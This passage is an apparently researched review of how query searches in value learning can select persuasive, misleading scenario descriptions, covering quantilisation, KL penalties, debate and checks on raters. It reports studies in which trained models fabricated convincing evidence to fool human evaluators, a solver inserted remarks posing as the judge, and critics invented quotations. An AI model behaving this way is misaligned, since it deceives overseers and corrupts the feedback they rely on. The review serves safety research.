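| Programs | the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct than before. In the first row, evaluators were wrong in 58.5 per cent of their decisions, which is worse than random guessing.

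The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the task, 71 to 90 per cent of them made more mistakes after the training, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Training made the models' wrong answers more convincing. The models had invented evidence before training too, but often the evidence was irrelevant or the argument contradicted itself. After training, the invented evidence supported the answer and the argument was consistent. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the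 full set, but its clearer layout let the evaluator find the mistake.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The models then answered correctly more often, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the faulty reward caused most of the harm, rather than the training method itself.

The models optimised against predictions of what other people would approve of, or against a rough imitation of how programmers check code. What they learned still worked on the evaluators, none of whom took part in the training. A trick must fool both the value model and the rater to succeed, and this experiment shows that many do.

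The experiment has limits. Nobody can properly read a passage of several thousand words in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues did not test how the evaluators would do with more time. The models were also small and are now old. However, a rater of distant futures can't look up the answer, and more time would help her only if she had something to check the description against.

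### Persuasive without special training

Today's commercial models can be very persuasive without further training. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared six of them with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models had instructions to rely on information, the approach an earlier study led by Hackenburg had found most effective.

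| Human persuaders | Extra points by which AI moved opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

A conversation with the AI moved people's opinions about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. That would be 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, a little under half the effect of Marta's story in the earlier example.

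In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The AI seems to have succeeded mainly because it could deliver so much information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match the debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool.

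Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. These are correlations, since false claims were not randomly assigned, but they suggest that a rater may respond to the sheer number of reasons in a description. A text that lists thirty advantages of the city could do better than one that lists five, even if the extra twenty-five add very little.

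The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more). Nobody knows much about life in 2090, so raters of distant futures may be especially easy to sway, although this experiment can't confirm it.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later and found that a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. This fading helps a voter whose election is months away. It helps less in a query loop, which collects the rater's verdict as soon as she finishes reading, before the shift can fade, and trains the value model on that verdict. The fading also doesn't prove that the original shift was a mistake, because people forget good reasons too.

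### How much carries over to searching for questions?

A search for queries doesn't have to train the program that writes them. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can write many candidate messages and use only the most persuasive one, as a politician might choose among speechwriters' drafts. The Old Bailey study ran 8,800 trials, 88 for each case, and speeches that distorted the evidence tended to win more belief. A program that kept only the most convincing of the 88 would therefore tend to keep one that distorted the evidence, even if no reward had encouraged distortion.

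How closely each experiment resembles a query search depends mostly on what its score favours:

| Experiment or search | What the score or instruction favours | Does it prefer one verdict? | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | the juror's belief in guilt | yes | a language model |
| Liang and colleagues | the user's immediate satisfaction | yes | not specified for satisfaction |
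| Wen and colleagues | predicted approval, or passing simple tests | yes | 45 people |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | agreement with a policy | yes | thousands of people |
| Search for high predicted reward | the value model's prediction of approval | yes | the rater |
| Search for disagreement | the spread of several models' predictions | no | the rater |

The question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues is the closest match to a search for high predicted reward. They trained models against a learned predictor of human approval, and people then judged the models' answers. A query loop would also retrain the value model on those verdicts, which here would have trained it to score highly the wrong answers that people accepted.

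The Old Bailey result is a weaker match, partly because the prosecutor could try its speeches on the actual juror thousands of times. A human rater might give only a few hundred verdicts, so a search would have much less chance to learn her particular weaknesses. The search would depend more on weaknesses that the value model had already picked up, as in the experiment with human evaluators.

The most common fault in the prosecutors' speeches also has no exact equivalent in a description of an imaginary city. The surveillance video was false because there was a record to compare it with, whereas Marta's canal contradicts nothing, since the city doesn't exist. Developers could create such a record by deciding the facts about the city before a program writes the description. Additions like the canal and omissions like the missing rule would then be as easy to find as the prosecutor's video.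 But checking the description against those facts wouldn't show whether it presents them in a slanted way.

The evidence is more indirect for a search based on disagreement. Such a search gains nothing from approval, so there is no reason to expect its descriptions to become steadily more flattering, the way the speeches became more damning. The figures for belief, satisfaction and approval in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much harm such a search would do.

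The reason the prosecutors' reward failed to favour honesty does carry over. A disagreement score doesn't depend on how a description makes the models disagree either, as the earlier example of the content model and the wording model showed, so the search may also settle on whatever divides the models most easily.

Researchers could test this with the Old Bailey cases. They could reward a prosecutor for speeches on which several models of the juror disagree, train those models on the juror's verdicts, and check whether the models get better or worse at predicting what the juror would conclude from the full evidence list. The experiment would still need human jurors to show anything about people.

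## How can the search be limited without losing useful questions?

To keep a search from settling on whatever raises its score, developers can penalise unlikely descriptions, search less hard, take the wording out of the search or ask smaller questions. All of these limits risk excluding useful questions, because the scenarios most worth asking about are often unusual.

### Penalising unlikely descriptions

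Reddy and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty on unlikely trajectories (a high λ in ReQueST) can keep the search away from interesting hypotheticals. Such a penalty works against gibberish, but persuasive text can be ordinary. A language model trained on thousands of novels will assign a fairly high likelihood to a girl who runs ahead to find her window, but its training data probably contained few cities where an agency moves every household once a decade. The search may therefore mostly penalize the unusual policy, which the developers want to ask about, and barely penalize the detail about the girl.

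A small change in λ can also switch the search from always choosing an irresistible description to never choosing it. Suppose such a description is 10,000 times less likely than a plain one of the same city but scores 10 points more. With λ = 1, it loses ln 10,000, or about 9.2 points, and is still chosen every time. With λ = 1.1, it loses about 10.1 points and is never chosen. The blog post *when to use quantilization* argues more generally that programs which maximise a mixture of score and likelihood tend to settle on a single option, so nothing limits the damage if that option has a hidden flaw.

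Developers who train language models usually penalise the KL divergence between the new model's output probabilities and the original model's, multiplied by a weight β. The best strategy under this penalty is to multiply the original probability of each text by exp(score / β) and rescale, so the model keeps producing a variety of texts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the value of the outputs rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that true value has no upper limit and errors in the score are independent of true value and *light-tailed*, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast.

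For a query loop, this is less comforting than it sounds. In the earlier illustration, the real worth of cities has a standard deviation of 1, and one description in 10,000 has a presentation effect of +10. A program that picks queries for high predicted approval under a KL penalty would choose as follows:

| Penalty weight β | Share of queries that are irresistible | Average real worth of the city |
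|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 66% | 1 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 2 |

The cities improve with each row of the table, as the theorem predicts. That might be enough for someone who wanted to build one of them, but a query loop trains on the verdicts, and almost every verdict in the bottom row is 10 points too high.

The assumption that errors are independent of real worth matters too. If descriptions can mislead the rater only about mediocre cities, the highest scores will all belong to mediocre cities, even if the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero at every level of real worth. Kwa and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind and say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

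### When the largest errors are too common

The same paper's main result is about *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, a program can reach an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily small, even though its outputs are no better than that model's. It does this by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors.

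Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Each row of this table shows a way to raise the average score by at least 10 points:

| Share of outputs with huge errors | Size of those errors | KL cost | Rényi cost (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 100 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 100 | over 1,000 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 10,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

The KL cost falls towards zero because it averages over all outputs, and hardly any of them have changed. The last column uses a different measure, the Rényi divergence:

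(1 / (α − 1)) log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

Here Q is the original distribution and P the new one. With α = 2, the formula squares each new probability, so making a very rare text much more common greatly increases the divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting this divergence prevents unbounded inflation of the score for a broad family of tails. The family includes many heavy tails but not power laws like the one in the table, although the divergence values there suggest a similar result.

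Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models to see which case applies. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked light-tailed, while one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with extreme rewards. The highest-reward string they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require about 13 units of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. So the extreme failure looks unlikely for those two models, at least with the search method used. The study did not measure how heavy the tail of presentation effects is in people.

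A rating scale from 0 to 10 rules out infinite scores and so prevents the catastrophic case, but a dreadful city can still get a 10. Capping the scale can also hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program with capped rewards, which has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. A value model could similarly learn to rate a good future and a vastly better one equally because both got a 10.

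Any likelihood penalty depends on the model that supplies the likelihoods. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced system if the original model is a Bayesian prediction of how a trusted person would act. Such a model has to spread its probability over whatever the person might do, which could include things the person never would do. Nobody has seen how an honest writer would describe real life in 2090, so a model predicting that description would have to spread its probability very widely. Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show this exact failure, but they trained a language model and found signs that the theory is relevant in practice.

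### Accepting good enough

Armstrong, who described siren and marketing worlds, recommends weaker searches. People could decide what counts as an acceptable world and pick one at random from all that qualify. A commenter suggested going through the worlds one by one and taking the first acceptable one. Armstrong preferred this to his own idea of ranking a limited random sample. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly not include a siren, but they probably wouldn't include a good world either, and he guessed that finding a good one might take a trillion.

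If the candidates come in random order, picking the first acceptable one gives the same odds as picking any acceptable one at random. In the illustration with city descriptions, the result depends on where developers set the bar:

| Lowest acceptable score | Descriptions searched on average | Chance of an irresistible one | Average real worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 | 2.7% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3,700 | 37% | 2.2 |
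| 5 | 9,600 | 96% | 0.2 |

A modest bar works well because good descriptions outnumber the irresistible ones. A high bar excludes most of the good ones, so the program again selects for seductiveness. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the options above the bar falls back to that of a random option as the bar rises.

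In a query loop, the program could stop searching at the first scenario whose acquisition score is high enough and show the rater that one. The value model would then learn somewhat less from each verdict than it would from the best available question, so the rater would have to answer more questions.

Armstrong also suggests limiting which worlds the search can reach. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future of humanity give 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33 million worlds. He expects a set this small to contain no marketing worlds, provided that none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself optimises for the inspectors' approval. Because the decisions are important, this set is also much more likely to include an acceptable world than 33 million worlds chosen at random.

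The search can be limited to choosing answers to 25 yes-or-no questions that people selected in advance, which allows about 33 million descriptions. This helps protect the rater because the search can't add details of its own, such as a canal. Limiting the number of descriptions does little by itself, since if one in 10,000 is irresistible, a random set of 33 million would contain over 3,000 of them. The restriction also means the search can't reach a future that depends on a decision the 25 questions don't cover.

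### Quantilisation

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more exact way to limit how hard a program optimises. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), calls this method *quantilisation*. The program starts from a distribution of options that people trust, such as the things a person might do, ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

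The method comes with a simple guarantee. If D(a) is the probability of option a in the trusted distribution, the program picks a with a probability of at most

D(a) / q

Suppose one description in 10,000 is manipulative. At worst, the score ranks all the manipulative ones in the top 1%. A program with q = 1% then picks one of them with probability 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%. This limit holds however extreme their presentation effects are, and developers don't have to know which descriptions are manipulative.

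But a query loop makes many such choices. Over 500 queries, up to 5 verdicts could come from manipulative descriptions, and the chance of at least one could be over 99 per cent. Five verdicts that are each 10 points too high raise the average of all 500 by only 0.1 points. But if all five are among only ten verdicts on compulsory moving, they raise the average for that policy by 5 points. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

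The guarantee is also useful only against features that are rare before the search. If one in 20 machine-written descriptions includes a sentimental portrayal of a child, q = 1% gives an upper limit of 500%, which has no effect because the share can never exceed 100%. Developers therefore need a source of plain descriptions before they search, and text from a language model that learned from advertising and fiction may not be plain enough.

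The same limit applies to useful questions. Suppose one description in a million in the trusted distribution resembles the trolley case that separates consequentialists from deontologists. With q = 1%, at most one query in 10,000 will resemble it, so a rater who answers 500 questions will probably never see one. Developers could have a program write far more dilemmas, but then they would have to trust the new distribution.

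*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the same trade-off for a practical version, which takes several samples from a generative model and returns the top one. With a single sample, the program is no more capable than a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Keeping the best of N samples raises the probability of any output by a factor of at most N, so choosing the best of 100 gives the same 1 per cent limit as above.

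Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee makes quantilisation the best choice. The true value of an option is its score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part can only be harmful, a quantiliser's expected true value is at least

expected score − k / q

where k is the average hidden harm in the trusted distribution. In the example, one description in 10,000 overstates its city by 10 points, so k is 0.001. The deduction is 0.1 points at q = 1% but 10 points at q = 0.01%. No other strategy can guarantee more under these conditions. But if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Descriptions can undersell a city as well as flatter it, so the condition may not hold for them.

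Carey also tested quantilisers in three games with faulty scores. A car earned points for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward instead of for hopping along, and fell over. A pinball program could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximisers exploited all three scores, and the quantilisers did better by the true standard each time. With q = 1%, the quantiliser also clearly beat simple imitation of human play in the hopping game. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the programs learned from samples of human play and only approximated a true quantiliser.

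### Keeping the wording out of the search

Another approach is to let the program search over facts, as in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, and have someone else describe what it finds. If the writer doesn't know the score, the search doesn't directly influence the text.

ReQueST partly follows this design. The network that turns compressed states into images is trained before the user labels anything, and the search can change only the compressed states. But the value model scores the images, so the search can still choose states for how they look. To remove all direct pressure on the wording, the acquisition function must depend only on the facts. Developers must also use the writer's first draft. If they request ten drafts and keep the one with the highest predicted approval, or replace writers whose descriptions score badly, they are searching over wording again.

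Some pressure can get through even with a strict separation. Suppose the writer describes anything involving children warmly and anything involving paperwork drily. Cities full of families will get higher verdicts than their content deserves, and the search will learn to propose them. A writer with a fixed template has fewer such habits, but the template would also omit the story of the widower who has to leave his neighbours, which helped one rater understand the rule.

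Choosing which facts to include causes a harder problem. Suppose the descriptions always cover housing, commuting and homelessness but leave out what residents are obliged to do. An agency that can order people to move can house everyone close to work, so the cities with the best commutes will tend to have the harshest rules. A search for cities that look good on the listed features will therefore find the harsh ones, even though every description is accurate and nobody decided to hide anything.

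Developers can reduce this by requiring every description to answer certain questions, such as what residents aren't allowed to refuse and who is worse off. They can also have someone who doesn't see the scores decide which facts to include. But the required questions cover only what their designers thought of, and the most unusual futures are the most likely to have drawbacks that nobody listed. This may be the method's most serious limitation, since developers search for hypothetical scenarios partly to find considerations they have overlooked.

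### Smaller questions

A short question leaves less room for influence. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano develops this idea in *universality and security amplification*, which discusses groups of people or AI systems that answer difficult questions together. He worries about an "attack", a message that makes a normally cooperative person stop cooperating. If a clever argument can do this to one person, showing it to ten copies of that person won't help. He proposes that the group break each large question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

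Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is roughly the probability that a well-meaning person who made up questions at random would come up with Q. The pieces become simpler if they don't reveal which question they came from. "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 parts, each part has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the whole. (He is sure that this isn't quite the right definition.)

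Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but not that 10³⁰ contain none. He thinks a team could test the lower figure directly. These are intuitions, since nobody has run the search. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ is the number of possible two-word sequences, and 10³⁰ corresponds to sequences of seven or eight words. Real English is more predictable, so a sentence can be several times longer before it reaches the same limits. Still, Marta's description has 74 words, far more than Christiano has in mind.

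A rater could easily answer small questions about her city, such as whether she would mind moving every ten years or how much better a 15-minute commute is than a 30-minute one. Such questions could come from thousands of cities, so a search can do little to tailor them to any one city.

The rater may not value each feature of a scenario independently. Suppose she would take 1 point off for regular moves that households may refuse, and nothing off for a rule against refusing in a city where nobody has to move. She would take 4 points off for the moves and the rule together, because the agency could then force her out of her home. A value model that adds up her separate answers would deduct only 1.

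Asking about combinations helps up to a point. Armstrong's 25 yes-or-no decisions give 25 single items, 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, compared with 33 million complete worlds. A rater could get through the pairs in a few days, and they would expose the problem with forced moves. She could not get through all the larger groups, and as the groups grow, each question gets closer to being a full description again.

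Christiano accepts that breaking up questions loses some abilities. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, translation quality will fall, because people can't fully explain how they translate. He hopes the group can make up for this by consulting outside sources. People may judge whether a society is humane or oppressive in a similar way, recognising it in the whole without being able to list the parts.

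He also warns that a series of harmless steps can be dangerous as a whole. A group might ask what the user wants, write down the answer and then ask which action is best by that description. Neither question contains an attack, but the group ends up optimising for a description that may be wrong. A value model built from small answers has the same weakness if an agent later optimises for its predictions.

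Developers could ask mostly small questions and add a few complete descriptions chosen at random rather than by search. These would expose an interaction that occurs in many cities. But if forced moves become intolerable only in a rare combination of circumstances, random descriptions would probably miss that combination, and finding it would take a search over whole cities.

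## How can misled answers be detected and corrected?

Limits on the search make misleading descriptions rarer, but some will still reach the rater. Developers can't identify them from her verdict alone, so they need a second source of information about a scenario such as Marta's city. The simplest way to get one is to describe the same city to the rater again.

### The same facts in other words

Suppose the developers have a list of facts about the city, and several writers each turn it into a description without seeing Marta's version. The rater's verdict on wording i, leaving out ordinary noise, is

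Hᵢ = V + b + uᵢ

V is her considered value, b is the presentation effect that all the wordings share, and uᵢ is the effect peculiar to wording i. Let s² be the variance of b + uᵢ, and let ρ be the share of it that comes from b, which is also the correlation between the presentation effects of any two wordings. Averaging k verdicts shrinks the variance of the u's to a k-th of its size but leaves b untouched. The variance that remains is

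s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the wordings err independently, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to s²/k. Otherwise the benefit is smaller:

| Number of wordings | Variance left if ρ = 0 | if ρ = 0.5 | if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |

With ρ = 0.5, four wordings reduce the typical error by only about a fifth, and no number of wordings can halve the variance. Four drafts from one language model will probably have a high ρ because they share the model's habits. A bare list, an account by a resident who likes the city, and an account by a resident who hates it should have a lower ρ.

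The formula also assumes that no wording was chosen because of its score. The search chose Marta's version that way, so it should not count as one of the k wordings. If three new wordings get 5, 6 and 5, their average is 5.3. Including Marta's 8 would raise it to 6.

Developers can't detect a shared bias by checking whether wordings agree, because b drops out when they subtract one verdict from another. If all four writers leave out the rule that households may not refuse to move, the rater may give the city 8 four times, although she would give it 5 if she knew about the rule. The spread between wordings measures only the u's, so developers would see perfect agreement whether every wording was fair or every wording misled her in the same way.

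Disagreement is also ambiguous, because people change their answers even when the wording stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants returned for up to ten sessions over two weeks, and every session included the same six pairs of patients among many others. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features.

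The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people. On three easy pairs, at least 99 per cent of answers matched the participant's usual choice, but on three controversial pairs, 12 to 14 per cent went against it. Developers testing how a new wording affects a verdict therefore also need to repeat the old wording, or they may mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the change.

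### Checks on a single rater

Other checks look at how the rater reached her verdict. Each catches a different problem:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the facts | a rule she overlooked or misread | a story that swayed her although she understood it |
| An option to decline | questions she can't answer | mistakes she feels sure about |
| A delay before the final verdict | moods and impressions that fade | facts she never learned |
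| Fresh raters | the influence of earlier queries | wordings that sway most people |

A factual question about the city might be what happens to a household that refuses to move. A rater who hardly noticed the words "may not refuse" would get it wrong. The question should be based on the list of facts rather than the description, because then a rater whose description left out the rule can't answer it either, which reveals the omission.

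Just asking people to confirm their choice seems to do little. In the larger kidney study, a window named the patient who would get the kidney and let participants go back. They did so in less than 2 per cent of the repeated trials, so most of the changes in their answers between sessions were probably not misclicks.

An option to decline is useful if people know when they don't know. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, offer some evidence for this. They had people read arguments for and against claims about unfamiliar science and then state how confident they were in their answers, from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3 per cent of these answers were correct. Among answers with a confidence of at least 75, the figure was 74 per cent, and at 85 it was 75 per cent, but only 27.6 per cent of the answers met that higher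 standard. Developers who kept only confident verdicts would thus lose most of their data. (Nobody in the study could decline, so it's also unclear which questions people would have skipped.)

These participants had heard both sides, and confidence is a poorer guide when people have heard only one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that some people who started with a wrong answer and kept it grew about twice as confident after talking to a single AI adviser as after a debate. A rater who has read only Marta's story has also heard just one side, so she may not want to decline.

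No study seems to have directly tested a compulsory delay for verdicts on scenarios. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the shifts in opinion that AI caused did fade, but over months, and a query loop can't wait that long for each answer. Haste isn't an obvious cause of unstable answers either. On the controversial kidney pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. More time to reflect would probably help most if the rater also got new material to consider.

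A long series of queries can change the person who answers them, so Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate. A new rater who has seen none of the earlier queries can reveal such a change. But she also has her own values, so a different score from her doesn't prove that the first rater was misled.

The kidney study gives a rough idea of how large this second problem is. Boerstler and colleagues trained models on each participant's answers from single sessions and compared their predictions for millions of possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6 per cent of the time, and models of different people agreed 73.4 per cent. The gap is surprisingly small, but training on single sessions left each model fewer answers to learn from, which makes people look less consistent than they are. Even simulated people who followed a fixed rule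 reached only 88.6 per cent agreement between sessions.

### Hearing the other side

A critic can tell the rater what a description should have mentioned, which none of these checks can do. Suppose one program, the advocate, argues for a high score and another, the critic, argues for a low one, and both can see the list of facts. If the description leaves out the compulsory moves, mentioning them helps the critic's case. The advocate can reply that regular moves give everyone a turn in the best flats. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement, called *debate*, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more information than they do. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

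Carro and colleagues ran the newest experiment with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, some of them about supersonic aircraft, in three turns of at most about 100 words each. About half of the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single adviser argued for a claim that could be true or false, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

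The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and some of the rise may simply reflect an unlucky start. The final scores differ by only nine points. Judging from the percentages, the groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues had found a similar pattern a year earlier with more judgements. Their 68 participants held strong views about COVID-19, either mainstream or sceptical, and judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with one adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, whereas the single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. That small average change hides how strongly the adviser influenced people:

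| First answer | What the adviser argued for | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| right | the right answer | 89.6% |
| right | the wrong answer | 49.3% |
| wrong | the right answer | 74.7% |
| wrong | the wrong answer | 18.9% |

About half of the people who had been right abandoned their answer after talking to an adviser who was wrong. A description that a search has picked for its appeal is like this adviser because it presents one side and nobody replies. Debate did less damage. Among people with mainstream views, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with an adviser.

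Earlier results on debate were mixed. According to Carro and colleagues' review of past work, short debates in 2022 didn't help judges answer questions about long texts they couldn't read in full. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models under similar conditions helped both human and AI judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, which is true of a critic who has the list of facts.

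Written criticism can help even without a reply. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to criticise summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead. However, the models appeared able to detect some flaws that they didn't mention, so if a critic doesn't mention the city's rules, the description may still be incomplete.

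All these experiments used questions with correct answers. Debate can establish that households are not allowed to refuse to move, but there is no correct answer for how many points the city should lose for that. Debate can still help when a search has picked details that bring only favourable considerations to mind. A critic who adds unfavourable ones gives the rater a more balanced set, though the debaters then influence which considerations she weighs.

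### When the better persuader wins

A critic who gains from a low score may also mislead. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to answer mathematics problems as the solver and attack the answers as the critic. A weaker model judged which was right. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one.

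Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its own accuracy fell. Late in training, almost all its answers contained remarks written as if by the judge or the critic. When there was a critic with a word limit, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and didn't collapse afterwards. The peak was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the solver was trained with the correct answers.

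The word limit mattered because the judge favoured length. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. The critic then often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge tended to believe it. Letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy, but both sides also resorted to capital letters and bold text.

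Telling the critic to be honest and confirm correct answers had no lasting effect. It often confirmed them early in training, but later it rarely conceded anything because it got no reward for conceding. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and they warn that value judgements may behave differently from mathematics. In the city example, the critic might invent a resident who died of grief after a move. Giving both sides the same word limit and letting them cite only listed facts would prevent that, but would also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle harm at length.

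Untrained critics invent fewer objections, though the rate depends on the subject. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of language-model judges, fabricated objections were rare on one set of questions (0.8 to 1.7 per cent) and more common on programming problems (3.0 to 10.7 per cent). The judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. If human raters of scenarios err in the same way, they need a critic more than an advocate.

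Showing many raters the same critique can also anchor them to the same view. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four reviewers rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have caused the closer agreement, but four people are too few to be sure. In the variance formula, a shared critique raises ρ, so the raters agree more while their average becomes no more reliable. Developers could give each rater a critique by a different critic.

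It also seems best to collect verdicts before raters talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers using a confidence-weighted vote, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate in small groups, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

### Training people to resist

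Developers can also prepare the rater. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. She predicts the next word, imitates model answers and then picks whichever of two answers will earn the higher reward. She sees how emotional appeals and flattering personal details get into the answers. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

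The 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money for no particular reason, and the third recommended hotels. People who had played the game had 42 per cent lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. If half of the untrained people had complied, about 37 per cent of the trained ones would have. The estimate is uncertain, as the data are consistent with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4 to 65 per cent. The payments were also imaginary, and Fan and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasts.

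The researchers also don't know why the game worked. Players scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted. Earlier studies they cite found that telling people a machine wrote a message doesn't reliably reduce its influence, so such labels can't replace the game.

For value learning, the main worry is that trained people also resisted the charity and the hotel recommendation. A rater who learns to distrust every moving detail may ignore the widower's story as well as the one about Marta's daughter. There is weak evidence that the game taught people to distinguish between appeals. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did, and less to the chatbot with no cause. The evidence is weak because these comparisons leave out everyone who refused.

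### Can a language model check the rater?

Language models are cheap enough to judge every query several times, and they can be more accurate than people. Rahman and colleagues gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of different people and had them judge the COVID-19 debates. The models were right 78.5 per cent of the time, and the human participants 70.1 per cent. But a model may have learned the facts about COVID-19 from its training data, so this advantage may not carry over to scoring a city in 2090, for which no training data contain the right answer.

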